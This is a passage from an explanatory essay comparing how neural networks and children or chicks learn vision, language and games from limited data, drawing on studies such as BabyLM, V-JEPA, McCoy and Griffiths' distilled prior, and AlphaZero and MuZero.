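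Kim and colleagues reported a larger saving when they started from a pretrained model. An average of eight models, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, beat a single model trained further on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold saving in data. The comparison favors the eight models because the single model used standard settings, and better settings alone accounted for about half of the improvement at 4 billion tokens.

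These gains are small compared with the difference Patel describes. Even if the savings from unlimited parameters and better training multiplied, which nobody has shown, the combined saving would be only about 44-fold (8.5 × 5.17). An evolved prior and a more efficient learning rule could each account for some of the rest.

Computation might replace far more data than the scaling law suggests if networks were trained in a completely different way. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully chosen datasets, with much bigger changes to the weights at each step. Such a network might perform badly for most of its training and then suddenly begin to generalise as well as a person. Gwern thinks the idea is unlikely to be right, but says researchers could test it by training models with several trillion parameters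 for relatively few steps.

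## Vision learned with and without built-in structure

The two main designs for image networks make different assumptions about pictures, and researchers can train both on the images that a child or a newborn chick sees. The results suggest that built-in structure helps most when data are scarce. They also show that a fairly general learner can learn to recognise objects from one animal's limited experience, although such learners have had much less success in learning how objects behave.

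### What the two designs assume

A convolutional network assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in a picture. Each unit computes:

output at (x, y) = Σ w(a, b) × pixel(x + a, y + b)

The offsets a and b cover only a small window, such as three pixels by three, which builds in the first assumption. The weights w depend on the offset but not on the position (x, y), so the network applies the same detector everywhere, which builds in the second. Later layers combine edges into parts and parts into objects. Convolution is a part of the evolved prior that engineers copied by hand. Zador and colleagues trace the design to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex, which Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun translated into artificial networks.

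A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and lets every patch draw on every other:

new value of patch i = Σ aᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from patch j, and the attention weight aᵢⱼ sets how much of it patch i takes. During training, the network learns how to calculate these weights from the contents and positions of the patches. At the start it has no information about which patches are neighbours, because their position labels are random numbers. If the patches of every picture were rearranged in the same way, a transformer would learn just as well, but a convolutional network would lose much of its advantage.

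Even a transformer has some built-in structure, because it keeps the pixels of each patch together and processes all patches with the same weights. Experiments that compare the two designs therefore measure only the value of additional structure.

### Small datasets and large ones

Google researchers introduced the vision transformer in 2020. When they trained it on the standard ImageNet collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images, it matched and then outperformed them. This is probably because a transformer has to learn from examples the structure that is built into convolution. With enough examples, it can also learn relationships between distant parts of a picture, which a convolutional network's small windows capture only through many layers.

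Later work weakened both parts of this result. Researchers at Facebook soon trained transformers to competitive accuracy on ImageNet alone by distorting the pictures in many ways and, in the best versions, using a convolutional network as a teacher. The training procedure supplied the prior that the architecture lacked. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers found that convolutional networks matched transformers when both had very large datasets and similar amounts of computation. Convolution may therefore be less of a handicap at large scale than the first comparison suggested.

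By 2025 transformers had nevertheless become the usual choice for the largest vision models. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these models, Meta's V-JEPA 2, was trained on more than 1.73 million hours of video. In October 2026, Zador and colleagues wrote that nearly all of the industry's investment in AI was going into transformers trained on massive fixed datasets. A company with billions of images has less need for convolution's assumptions, and it can use much the same design for text, so the popularity of transformers doesn't show that they learn better from little data.

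### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

If convolution captures part of what evolution built into the brain, a convolutional network might resemble the visual cortex before it has learned anything. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested this in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes their method:

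1. They built dozens of networks with random weights, using convolutional, transformer and fully connected designs, and made the last layer of each up to orders of magnitude wider.
2. They gave the networks pictures for which they also had brain recordings. These included the activity of single neurons in V4 and IT, two areas that macaque monkeys use to recognise objects, and brain scans of people.
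3. They looked for weighted sums of each network's outputs that predicted the brain responses.
4. They compared the predictions with those from AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

| Brain area | Best untrained convolutional networks |
|---|---|
| Monkey IT | Rivalled trained AlexNet in some cases |
| Human early visual cortex | Approached trained AlexNet |
| Human higher visual areas | About 70% of trained AlexNet's score |

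Widening the transformers and fully connected networks helped only a little. The convolutional networks lost much of their advantage when the researchers shuffled the pixels, so that each detector received scattered points instead of a patch. Shuffling left the number of parameters about the same, so this loss suggests that the resemblance comes from the local structure and not from size alone.

According to SciTechDaily, Bonner argued that if training on massive data were the crucial factor, architecture alone could not have produced brain-like systems. The scores support a weaker conclusion. The untrained networks fell well short of AlexNet, a modest standard from 2012, in the human brain areas most closely involved in recognising things. Step 3 also involves learning, since the researchers fitted the weighted sums to brain data, and a very wide layer offers many random features to choose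 from.

A network can also produce responses that resemble the brain's without being good at recognizing what is in an image. Kazemian and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of their best untrained network, and it was far worse than AlexNet at naming types of scene. To see how this is possible, suppose that 90% of the variation in a neuron's response depends on edges and textures, and the other 10% on which object is present. A model that captures the first part perfectly and none of the second will have a correlation of about 0.95 with the neuron (the square root of 0.9), but it will contain no information about which object is present.

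*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports an evolutionary search for convolutional designs whose responses match the brain's. With random weights, the resulting networks matched brain data more closely than trained image classifiers did. But because the search selected designs for this match, their design already contained information about the brain.

### Chicks and networks in the same room

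A more direct test of learning gives an animal and a network the same visual world. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University does this with newborn chicks. In the main experiment, 35 chicks hatched in darkness, and each spent a week alone in a chamber where screens showed one virtual object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed that object and the opposite screen showed an unfamiliar one. A chick was scored as correct if it spent more time near the familiar object. The chicks recognised the object from the familiar range of angles and from 11 new ranges, even though a new view could differ more from the old view than the unfamiliar object did.

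The laboratory then recreated the chamber in a video game engine and moved a simulated animal through it to collect images. Pandey, Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks on these images without labels (*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, 2024). They froze each network and trained a simple classifier to use its outputs to tell the two objects apart. They trained the classifier on 11 ranges of viewing angles and tested it on a twelfth, where chance accuracy was 50%.

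| Convolutional network | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | about 80% |

Adding layers builds in more spatial structure, and with random weights the 34-layer network was right three-quarters of the time. But it gained only about four percentage points from learning, and the 10-layer network overtook it. In this task, built-in structure replaced some learning without raising the final accuracy. The 4-layer network in the table learned from the order of the images, while the other two learned from single images that the researchers had altered.

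Transformers also succeeded. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained them with this loss:

loss = −log [(e^(s(t, t+1)/τ) + e^(s(t, t+2)/τ)) / Σₖ e^(s(t, k)/τ)]

The function s measures how similar the network's outputs for two images are, k runs over the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. The loss is low if the output for an image resembles the outputs for the next two frames and differs from the rest. Three frames cover about 300 milliseconds, during which the viewing angle changes but the object stays the same, so the network learns to ignore changes of angle. Transformers trained this way did at least as well as the chicks, except the smallest, which did worse. Convolutional networks with a similar loss did 7.3% better than the transformers, and 19.6% better than a second type of transformer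 that learned by filling in hidden parts of the video.

The loss contains its own assumption, that images close together in time usually show the same thing. Chicks seem to rely on this too. Pandey and colleagues cite experiments in which chicks failed to form normal representations of objects that moved too fast or too jerkily. They also found that the time-based networks mostly did well and badly on the same angles as the chicks.

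The networks had one advantage in this comparison, because the classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, whereas the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object. Pandey and colleagues therefore ran another test in which each network reconstructed the pictures. The error was larger for the unfamiliar object in the convolutional network and three of the four transformers. These networks could therefore tell the objects apart without labels, but the test doesn't measure their performance on the same scale as the chicks'.

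The amounts of data are harder to compare. At ten images a second for half of each day, a chick would receive about three million images in its first week, while the networks had at most 80,000 different ones. But the 2023 transformers went through their images 100 times, for eight million presentations. On a fast machine, repetition can replace some new experience, and it may have done so here.

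The task is also narrow. Networks trained on video full of objects and places, recorded by cameras that adults wore, did about as well at it as networks trained in the nearly empty chamber. Garimella et al. (2024) set a harder task in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*. Chicks raised with one object on one background had to recognise it on new backgrounds and from new angles. Garimella and colleagues say the same test revealed core limitations in current machine-learning methods.

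### Where the prior went

*Computational origins of shape perception*, by Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), tests whether a transformer can also learn to group new objects by shape, as chicks do even after growing up with a single object. The researchers made 16 test objects by combining four shapes with four colours. Untrained transformers grouped them by colour, while transformers trained on a simulated chick's views of one rotating object grouped them by shape. Transformers did not learn to group by shape when the researchers restricted where the simulated chick could look or move, so the variety of views mattered more than the number of objects.

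However, the training procedure itself encouraged the networks to ignore colour. The researchers cropped and blurred the images, turned 20% of them grey, and altered the colours of 80%, and the networks had to treat the altered versions of an image as the same thing. Pandey and colleagues recognised the problem and replaced these alterations with a model of the retina, whose uneven distribution of rods and cones changes an image as the eye moves. This also helped the networks learn shape. The retina model makes the result more realistic, but the retina itself evolved, so part of the prior is now built into the eye rather than the brain.

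In *Solving the origins of knowledge*, an essay for the International Congress of Infant Studies, Wood describes the networks as blank slates and argues that core mental skills can develop without innate building blocks. The experiments support the claim that nobody has to build in knowledge of particular shapes or objects, but not the broader claim that a learner needs no prior. The networks started with patches, a rule about time and a simulated body that explored, and a real chick also inherits the urge to approach the object it imprints on.

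### Video from children's heads

Children live in a much richer world than the chicks did. The SAYCam collection contains 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks without labels on about 200 hours of video from one child, then tested how useful the learned features were for tasks such as recognising objects. On average, the best networks reached 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. The results were similar for the other two children.

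Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) added words by training a network to match video frames from 61 hours of the same child's recordings with what people were saying at the time. In a test with 22 common words, the network picked the right one of four pictures for a word about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored about 67% on the same test. A child's experience therefore contains enough information for a general method to learn some links between words and objects, though that is still far from learning a language.

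Orhan's work suggests that the remaining gap in object recognition might be mostly due to scale. Orhan trained transformers of different sizes on up to 5,000 hours of video resembling human experience, and also increased the image resolution. From these results, Orhan predicted in 2023 that a transformer with 2.5 billion parameters could reach roughly human accuracy on ImageNet after 20,000 hours of video, or 2.3 years of continuous viewing. If this is right, object recognition needs no more visual experience than a person gets in childhood. But the prediction extrapolates from smaller networks, and ImageNet tests only one part of vision.

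A child's inherited preferences influence what the camera records, so the video used to train these networks already contained part of the evolved prior.

### Intuitive physics from video

Spelke's core knowledge theory proposes an innate system for understanding objects, which goes beyond being born with eyes and learning rules. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested whether a network needs such a system to learn how objects behave.

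Garrido and colleagues' model, V-JEPA, is a transformer that learns by filling gaps in video. Researchers hide part of a clip, and the model predicts an abstract description of the missing part instead of its pixels. It learns these descriptions at the same time, so nobody has to define an object for it. The test resembles one for babies, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. The model receives two nearly identical videos, one of which contains something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. It makes predictions as each video plays, and its answer counts as correct if the prediction error is larger for the impossible one.

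V-JEPA chose correctly 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and 66% and 62% of the time on two other benchmarks. Chance is 50% on all three. Untrained networks, a model that predicted pixels, and large language models that could process video all did much worse on IntPhys. The researchers picked the video length that gave each model its best score on each property, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

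The model learned some principles much better than others. A smaller version detected violations of object permanence 86% of the time on IntPhys and objects hanging without support 98% of the time on a second benchmark. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself to learn about them.

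V-JEPA still scored above 70% on each IntPhys property when its training set contained only 128 hours of unique video. The model went through those hours about 2,000 times, so it processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, which is more than a baby gets. This shows that a machine can learn a good deal from a small amount of video if it can replay it quickly, but not that a baby could learn the same things from watching those 128 hours once.

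Garrido and colleagues conclude that an understanding of intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. A harder benchmark, IntPhys2, has since made the extent of that understanding doubtful. It uses more realistic lighting and shadows, and in some scenes the camera moves. Su and colleagues trained V-JEPA on SAYCam and compared it with three other models:

| Model | Training video | Score on IntPhys2 |
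|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, trained on SAYCam | 472 hours | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | more than 1.73 million hours | 52% |
| VideoMAE, trained on SAYCam | hundreds of hours | 53% |
| V-JEPA, trained on tutorial videos | 128 hours | 54% |
| People | | 96% |

The model in the fourth row is the one Garrido and colleagues trained on 128 hours of video. Its success on simple scenes almost disappeared on realistic ones, so it probably learned some regularities but not a general expectation about objects. More video helped little, as V-JEPA 2 trained on almost 3,700 times as many hours as the SAYCam model and scored only two points higher.

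This failure doesn't prove that core knowledge has to be innate. SAYCam's recordings add up to less time than a three-month-old has spent awake. V-JEPA models of this kind process only three or four seconds of video at a time, which makes hidden objects hard to track. They also learn from video without acting, and Su and colleagues suspect that children learn physics partly by comparing their own movements with what they see.

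Experiments on newborn chicks suggest that too few hours of viewing is not the whole explanation, although choosing between two screens is easier than judging a realistic video. In object permanence experiments by Wood and colleagues, one group of chicks succeeded after only a few days of watching an object in full view. Other chicks grew up seeing only violations of object permanence and still favoured the screen that the object had entered.

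## Language learned with and without built-in structure

A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model reads. Linguists have argued since the 1960s that children could not do this without inherited knowledge of grammar. Researchers have since trained networks on about as many words as a child hears, and these networks learn a good deal of grammar, though generally less than people do. In one experiment, researchers gave a network a prior for language and measured how much data the prior saved.

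### How large the gap is

Patel's figure of 200 million words by adulthood, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to 210 million words in 18 years at 16 waking hours a day. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a lower range of 2 to 7 million words a year for children, or 36 to 126 million in 18 years. In an interview for Stanford Engineering's *Future language learning*, the cognitive scientist Michael Frank put the total for a 16-month-old at about 15 million words.

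| What the comparison counts | Person | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by 16 months, against GPT-3 (2020) | 15 million | 500 billion | 33,000 |
| Words by adulthood, Patel's rate | 200 million | 10–200 trillion | 50,000–1 million |
| Words by adulthood, 2 million a year | 36 million | 10–200 trillion | 280,000–5.6 million |
| All sensory input by adulthood | 100 billion | 10–200 trillion | 100–2,000 |

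The last row counts everything a person sees, hears and reads, using a round number from Patel's range of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. This shrinks the gap several hundredfold, but there is no natural way to convert a second of vision into words, so the number depends on how finely one divides the picture.

Patel doubts that the sensory tokens matter much, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he cites no measurements, and a deaf child with signing parents may see a great deal of language. Blind people still hear and touch things, and deaf people still see them, so their example doesn't show that people could do without all of these senses at once. Deaf children who have no access to sign language in their early years often have lasting trouble with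 grammar, so the amount of early language seems to matter.

The ratios also compare different achievements. A leading model uses its trillions of tokens to learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages as well as English grammar. Researchers have to train models on less data to find out how much grammar alone requires.

### The poverty of the stimulus

English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could infer two rules: move the first "is" in the sentence, or move the "is" of the main clause. The rules give different results only for more complicated sentences, such as "The dog that is barking is hungry". The first rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", a mistake that children hardly ever make, although they seldom hear sentences that would show that rule to be wrong.

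Language learning poses the same problem as the number puzzle, with grammars in place of curves. Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that children hear speech consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet reliably arrive at the same complex rules. He concluded that they must be born with constraints specific to language, which he called Universal Grammar. Linguists call this the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

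Large language models write grammatical English and seem to have no such constraints built in, so they show that a fairly general learner can acquire grammar from examples. But Chomsky's argument is about the data a child gets, and these models are trained on thousands of times as much. Their success is compatible with his claim that a child's data are too poor for a learner without the right prior to learn grammar.

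Training on realistic input tests the argument more directly. In 2023 Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on transcripts of conversations with children, then tested them on forming questions. The networks predicted ordinary speech well, but their questions fitted the wrong rule better than the right one. Transformers trained on 10 million words of realistic input have since generalised correctly on several constructions of this kind, though less efficiently than children.

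Training a network on a child's input doesn't settle how children learn language. If the network learns a rule, the rule is learnable without Universal Grammar, but children might still use inherited knowledge to learn it. If the network fails, another general learner might succeed. Languages, like mathematics, may also have adapted to people, because each generation passes on only what its children can learn.

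### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, is a yearly competition to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the upper limit is 100 million words because children can acquire language from fewer than that.

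The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), which reviews the first three rounds and related work, lists the following best entries.

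| Round | Model | Main change | Share of training text from conversations with children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ELC-BERT | Each layer can draw on all earlier layers | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-BERT | Learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words | 10% |
| 3, 10 million words | AMLM-Hard Decay | Hides easy words less often | 0% |
| 3, 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | Hides easy words less often | 29% |

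Most of the successful changes were to the architecture and the training objective. In the first round, Warstadt and colleagues found that these two and the preparation of the text helped most. Ordering the text by difficulty did not reliably help, whether entrants measured difficulty by sentence length, vocabulary variety or grammatical complexity. Choosing what to train on according to the model's own predictions worked better, and both models from the third round do a version of this. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes another approach that worked in several languages, in which the model first had to fill in missing nouns and verbs, and later conjunctions, adjectives and other kinds of word.

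*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) also reports a strong positive correlation between a model's score and the FLOP used to train it. Adding pictures to the text brought no improvement, which is surprising if children learn language efficiently because of their other senses. It may only mean that current methods combine words and pictures badly.

The word limits are less strict than they seem because entrants can train a model on the same text repeatedly. In the first two rounds, they could repeat the text without limit, and in the third they could make at most ten passes. Ten passes through 100 million words expose a model to a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers argued that people can keep learning from memories of what they have heard, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify this assumption.

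A second loophole is that entrants may choose their own text, including text written by a much larger language model whose training data does not count toward the limit. A third of GPT-BERT's text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by such a model. *Evaluating distillation methods for data-efficient syntax learning* (2025) shows that small networks learned from far fewer sentences when they could copy a trained model's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of seeing only the word that came next.

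Even with these advantages, models trained on child-sized datasets generally score below people on grammar tests. Training on text that resembles what children hear has had mixed effects, and the best 10-million-word model of the third round had no conversations with children in its training data. Bazin and colleagues infer that networks and children learn in importantly different ways. The tests are also disputed. Some linguists point out that people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative, and others argue that the probability a model gives a sentence depends mainly on its meaning.

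### A prior transferred into a network

The BabyLM entrants looked for whatever raised their scores. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) instead chose a particular prior and tried to put it into a network. They started from a Bayesian program that Yang and Piantadosi describe in *One model for the learning of language*. The program learns artificial languages from a few examples by searching for a short rule that explains them, but it is too slow to learn English from millions of words. A network can handle that much text, but it normally lacks the preference for short rules.

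An artificial language here is a set of strings that follow a rule. "One or more copies of AB", for example, gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, much as English can add one phrase after another in "the vase on the table in the library". McCoy and Griffiths transferred the prior in three steps:

1. They wrote a program that builds random languages from a few basic operations, such as joining two pieces, choosing between them, repeating a piece, or making two parts of a string match. Languages that need few operations are more likely, and this preference is the prior.
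2. They drew 25,000 languages from the program.
3. They used the languages to adjust a network's starting weights. For each language, they trained a temporary copy of the network on 10 to 200 strings and tested it on 1,000 strings from the same language. They then changed the original starting weights so that a new copy would have learned that language better.

With φ for the starting weights and θ for the weights of the copy, the third step is:

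- inner loop: θ = Train(φ, a few strings from the language)
- outer loop: φ ← φ − β × (gradient of the copy's test error with respect to φ)

Here β sets the size of the change. The outer loop rewards the network only for learning a new language quickly, not for knowing a particular one. When McCoy and Griffiths instead trained a network on all 25,000 languages mixed together, it performed substantially worse.

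They then tested the network on the 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, with between 1 and 10,000 example strings. They scored the network by comparing its 25 most likely strings with the 25 most likely strings in each true language.

| Learner | Examples needed for a given score | Time to learn one language |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program | baseline | 1 minute to 7 days |
| Network with the transferred prior | close to the baseline | 10 milliseconds to 5 minutes |
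| Same network with random starting weights | about 10 times the baseline | not reported |

The two networks had the same architecture and learning procedure, so the starting weights account for the difference. As a check, McCoy and Griffiths removed repetition from the operations in step 1. The resulting network needed more examples to learn languages with repetition, which is good evidence that the intended preference had carried over to the network.

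Acquiring the prior took much more data than it saves on any one language. The copies trained on about 2.6 million strings, an average of 105 per language, and the tests needed at least 25 million more. But a computer can easily generate these strings. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths say that a single 21-kilobyte file of code produced the whole dataset. The file is less than 0.3% of the size Yudkowsky estimates for the brain's wiring instructions, yet it shaped a network with roughly 17 million weights. A very small description can therefore yield a useful prior, given enough computation to work out its consequences.

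The prior helped much less with English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to their children and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. The network with the prior scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75. According to the preprint, the prior helped more when a small network was trained on only a thirty-second of the text, or about 270,000 words, reducing perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

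The largest networks gained little from the prior when they were trained on very little English. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a network needs some English before it can apply a prior learned on ten symbols to a vocabulary of 17,000 words. The prior did help with sentences that repeat a structure, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". Its other effects were less predictable. The network became more likely to predict a sentence it had just seen, as people do, but removing the operation that was supposed to cause this made no difference.

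*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, August 2026) disputed that the network had received a Bayesian prior at all. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas starting weights affect only where learning begins. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through small sets of examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for about 50 passes, it began to memorise its examples and got worse at predicting new strings, most clearly in languages with many possible strings.

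They also tested longer strings than the original score covered. In one language, each string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 As, the network could tell where a string should end only up to 38 As, while the Bayesian program had found the exact rule and could handle any length. But the same experiment also shows the prior's effect, because after just ten examples, none with more than four As, the network was correct up to 51 As.

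The network did receive a prior, in the broad sense that includes starting weights, but further training could wear it away. By contrast, object permanence in Wood and colleagues' chicks survived thousands of contrary examples. An equally durable artificial prior would need protection during learning, such as a penalty for moving too far from the starting weights or a limit on which weights can change.

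### The infant study behind the headlines of August 2026

News reports in August 2026 that babies learn language far more efficiently than AI were based on interviews, not on a new experiment comparing the two. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, summarised the interviews from an MIT Technology Review feature, *Kids outlearn AI*. In that feature, Frank said that toddlers start to produce sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words, and that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would become "a nonsense generator" if trained on 30 million. This is compatible with the BabyLM results, because BabyLM tests whether models can pick the better of two sentences, which is much easier than producing good ones.

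The feature also describes Princeton's First 1,000 Days project, whose main modelling result differs from what the headlines suggest. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network starting from random weights learned speech sounds and words from what one child heard at home.

The researchers put cameras and microphones in the homes of 15 American families and recorded 12 to 14 hours a day for most of each child's first 1,000 days. They have modelled eight of the children so far, using 6 to 27 million words of surrounding speech for each child. Every month, the parents reported which words on a standard list their child knew. The age at which the children knew half the list ranged from 12 to 22 months.

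Raviv and colleagues trained a separate network for each child, presenting the speech in the order it occurred. One part of the network learned to divide sound into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. When a sequence of units became reliably predictable, the program added it to a dictionary. At the end of each simulated day, the network also replayed some speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones.

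The units came to match the sounds of English, and the dictionaries grew to thousands of words at about the pace of the corresponding child's vocabulary. The network needed replay to achieve this match. That gives some support to the BabyLM organisers' argument for repetition, but it doesn't show that babies use replay.

Although the network started with random weights, it had help from two programs that had already learned from other people's speech. Home recordings are noisy, so Raviv and colleagues used one program to transcribe them and the other, a speech synthesiser, to read the transcripts aloud. This removed much of the difficulty that a baby faces. The researchers also adjusted three settings for each child, including the amount of replay, so the close match to individual children is partly a result of fitting.

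The comparison of vocabularies is also loose. A word entered the network's dictionary when its sounds became predictable, whereas the parents reported the words their child understood. Linking words to things is a separate problem. Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child* (2024) reports that the network trained on one child's head-camera video made some progress on this problem with only about 250,000 spoken words. Neither network had to learn to form a question, so neither is a test of Chomsky's claim about grammar.

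## Games and puzzles learned with and without human knowledge

Researchers can use games to remove human knowledge from a learner one piece at a time and measure how its performance changes. DeepMind's programs became superhuman at Go and chess without studying any human games, and later without being told the rules. They still relied on structure their designers had chosen, and they needed far more play than a person does. By the end of 2026, AI models could learn unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people, but these models had first learned from human data.

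### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating moves from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random weights, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

Later that year Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Their program, AlphaZero, uses a network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. It learns in a loop:

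1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much. This tree search produces a new set of move probabilities, π.
2. The program chooses moves for both sides this way until the game ends with a result, z.
3. Gradient descent changes the weights, θ, to reduce the loss (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

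The first term of the loss penalises wrong forecasts, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The search looks ahead, so it usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to choose those moves without searching, which improves the next search.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | Won, drawn, lost |
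|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60, 0, 40 |

A person who played ten games of chess a day for 50 years would finish 182,500 games. AlphaZero played about 240 times as many during its chess training, which took nine hours because 5,000 specialised processors generated the games.

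AlphaZero also used less knowledge about Go than AlphaGo Zero. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, and AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight versions of each position. AlphaZero did not, but it was still slightly stronger, according to *Learning to Play*, a 2026 textbook. However, it had played more than four times as many games, so the extra data may have made up for the missing knowledge. In a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues gave the network a plain list of possible chess and shogi moves instead of a grid that matched the board. The network trained slightly more slowly but ended up almost equally strong.

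### What the programs kept

Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero as starting *tabula rasa*, with no knowledge of the games except their rules. But those rules gave the search a perfect simulator, which could compute the position that would follow any sequence of moves and determine who had won. The designers also matched the network's inputs to the grid of the board and used the typical number of legal moves to set how much the program should explore. They also built in tree search and a convolutional network.

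In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus objects that AlphaZero has a great deal of innate structure. He treats thinking as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing in the first three. AlphaZero's programmers supplied its tree search, and its convolutional layers suit Go because many local patterns mean nearly the same thing anywhere on the board.

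Marcus contrasts AlphaZero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He suspects that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaZero owes part of its strength to the structure built into it. This is a plausible guess, but he had no test results to support it. His point about flexibility is firmer. People can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game or switch to a board of another size, whereas AlphaZero needed a programmer to supply the new rules and then had to train again. In that respect AlphaZero had more specific innate knowledge than people, who have to learn the rules of Go.

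DeepMind's MuZero, which followed in 2019, removed the supplied rules from the search. It learns three functions:

- s₀ = h(observations), which turns what the program sees into an internal state
- (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ), which predicts the reward and the next state after action aₖ
- (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ), which rates moves and forecasts the result, as AlphaZero's network does

The search then runs through predicted states instead of real positions. These states don't have to look like a board, as long as they help to predict rewards, good moves and results. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. AlphaZero's strength therefore didn't depend on being given the rules. But MuZero kept the tree search and the convolutional network, and it still needed access to the real game while it learned.

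Learning a model of the game can also reduce the amount of data a system needs. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, beat human testers' scores on the median Atari game after two hours of play, about as much practice as the testers had. It still played some games badly, and a person usually understands the basics of an Atari game within minutes.

### What people bring to a new game

People learn games quickly partly because they can guess what the objects on screen do. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps by changing a game's appearance while keeping its structure the same.

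In one simple game, a robot climbs past enemies to reach a princess. Forty people with no instructions finished it in about a minute, using some 3,000 key presses. Another forty played a version with textures that hid what each object was, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 presses. A learning program took about four million actions on either version, about 1,300 times as many as people needed on the normal game and about 600 times as many as they needed on the disguised one.

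The main experiment used a larger game in which players must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Dubey and colleagues recruited 120 new people for each version.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Game turned on its side, so that things fall sideways | about 3 | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than original |
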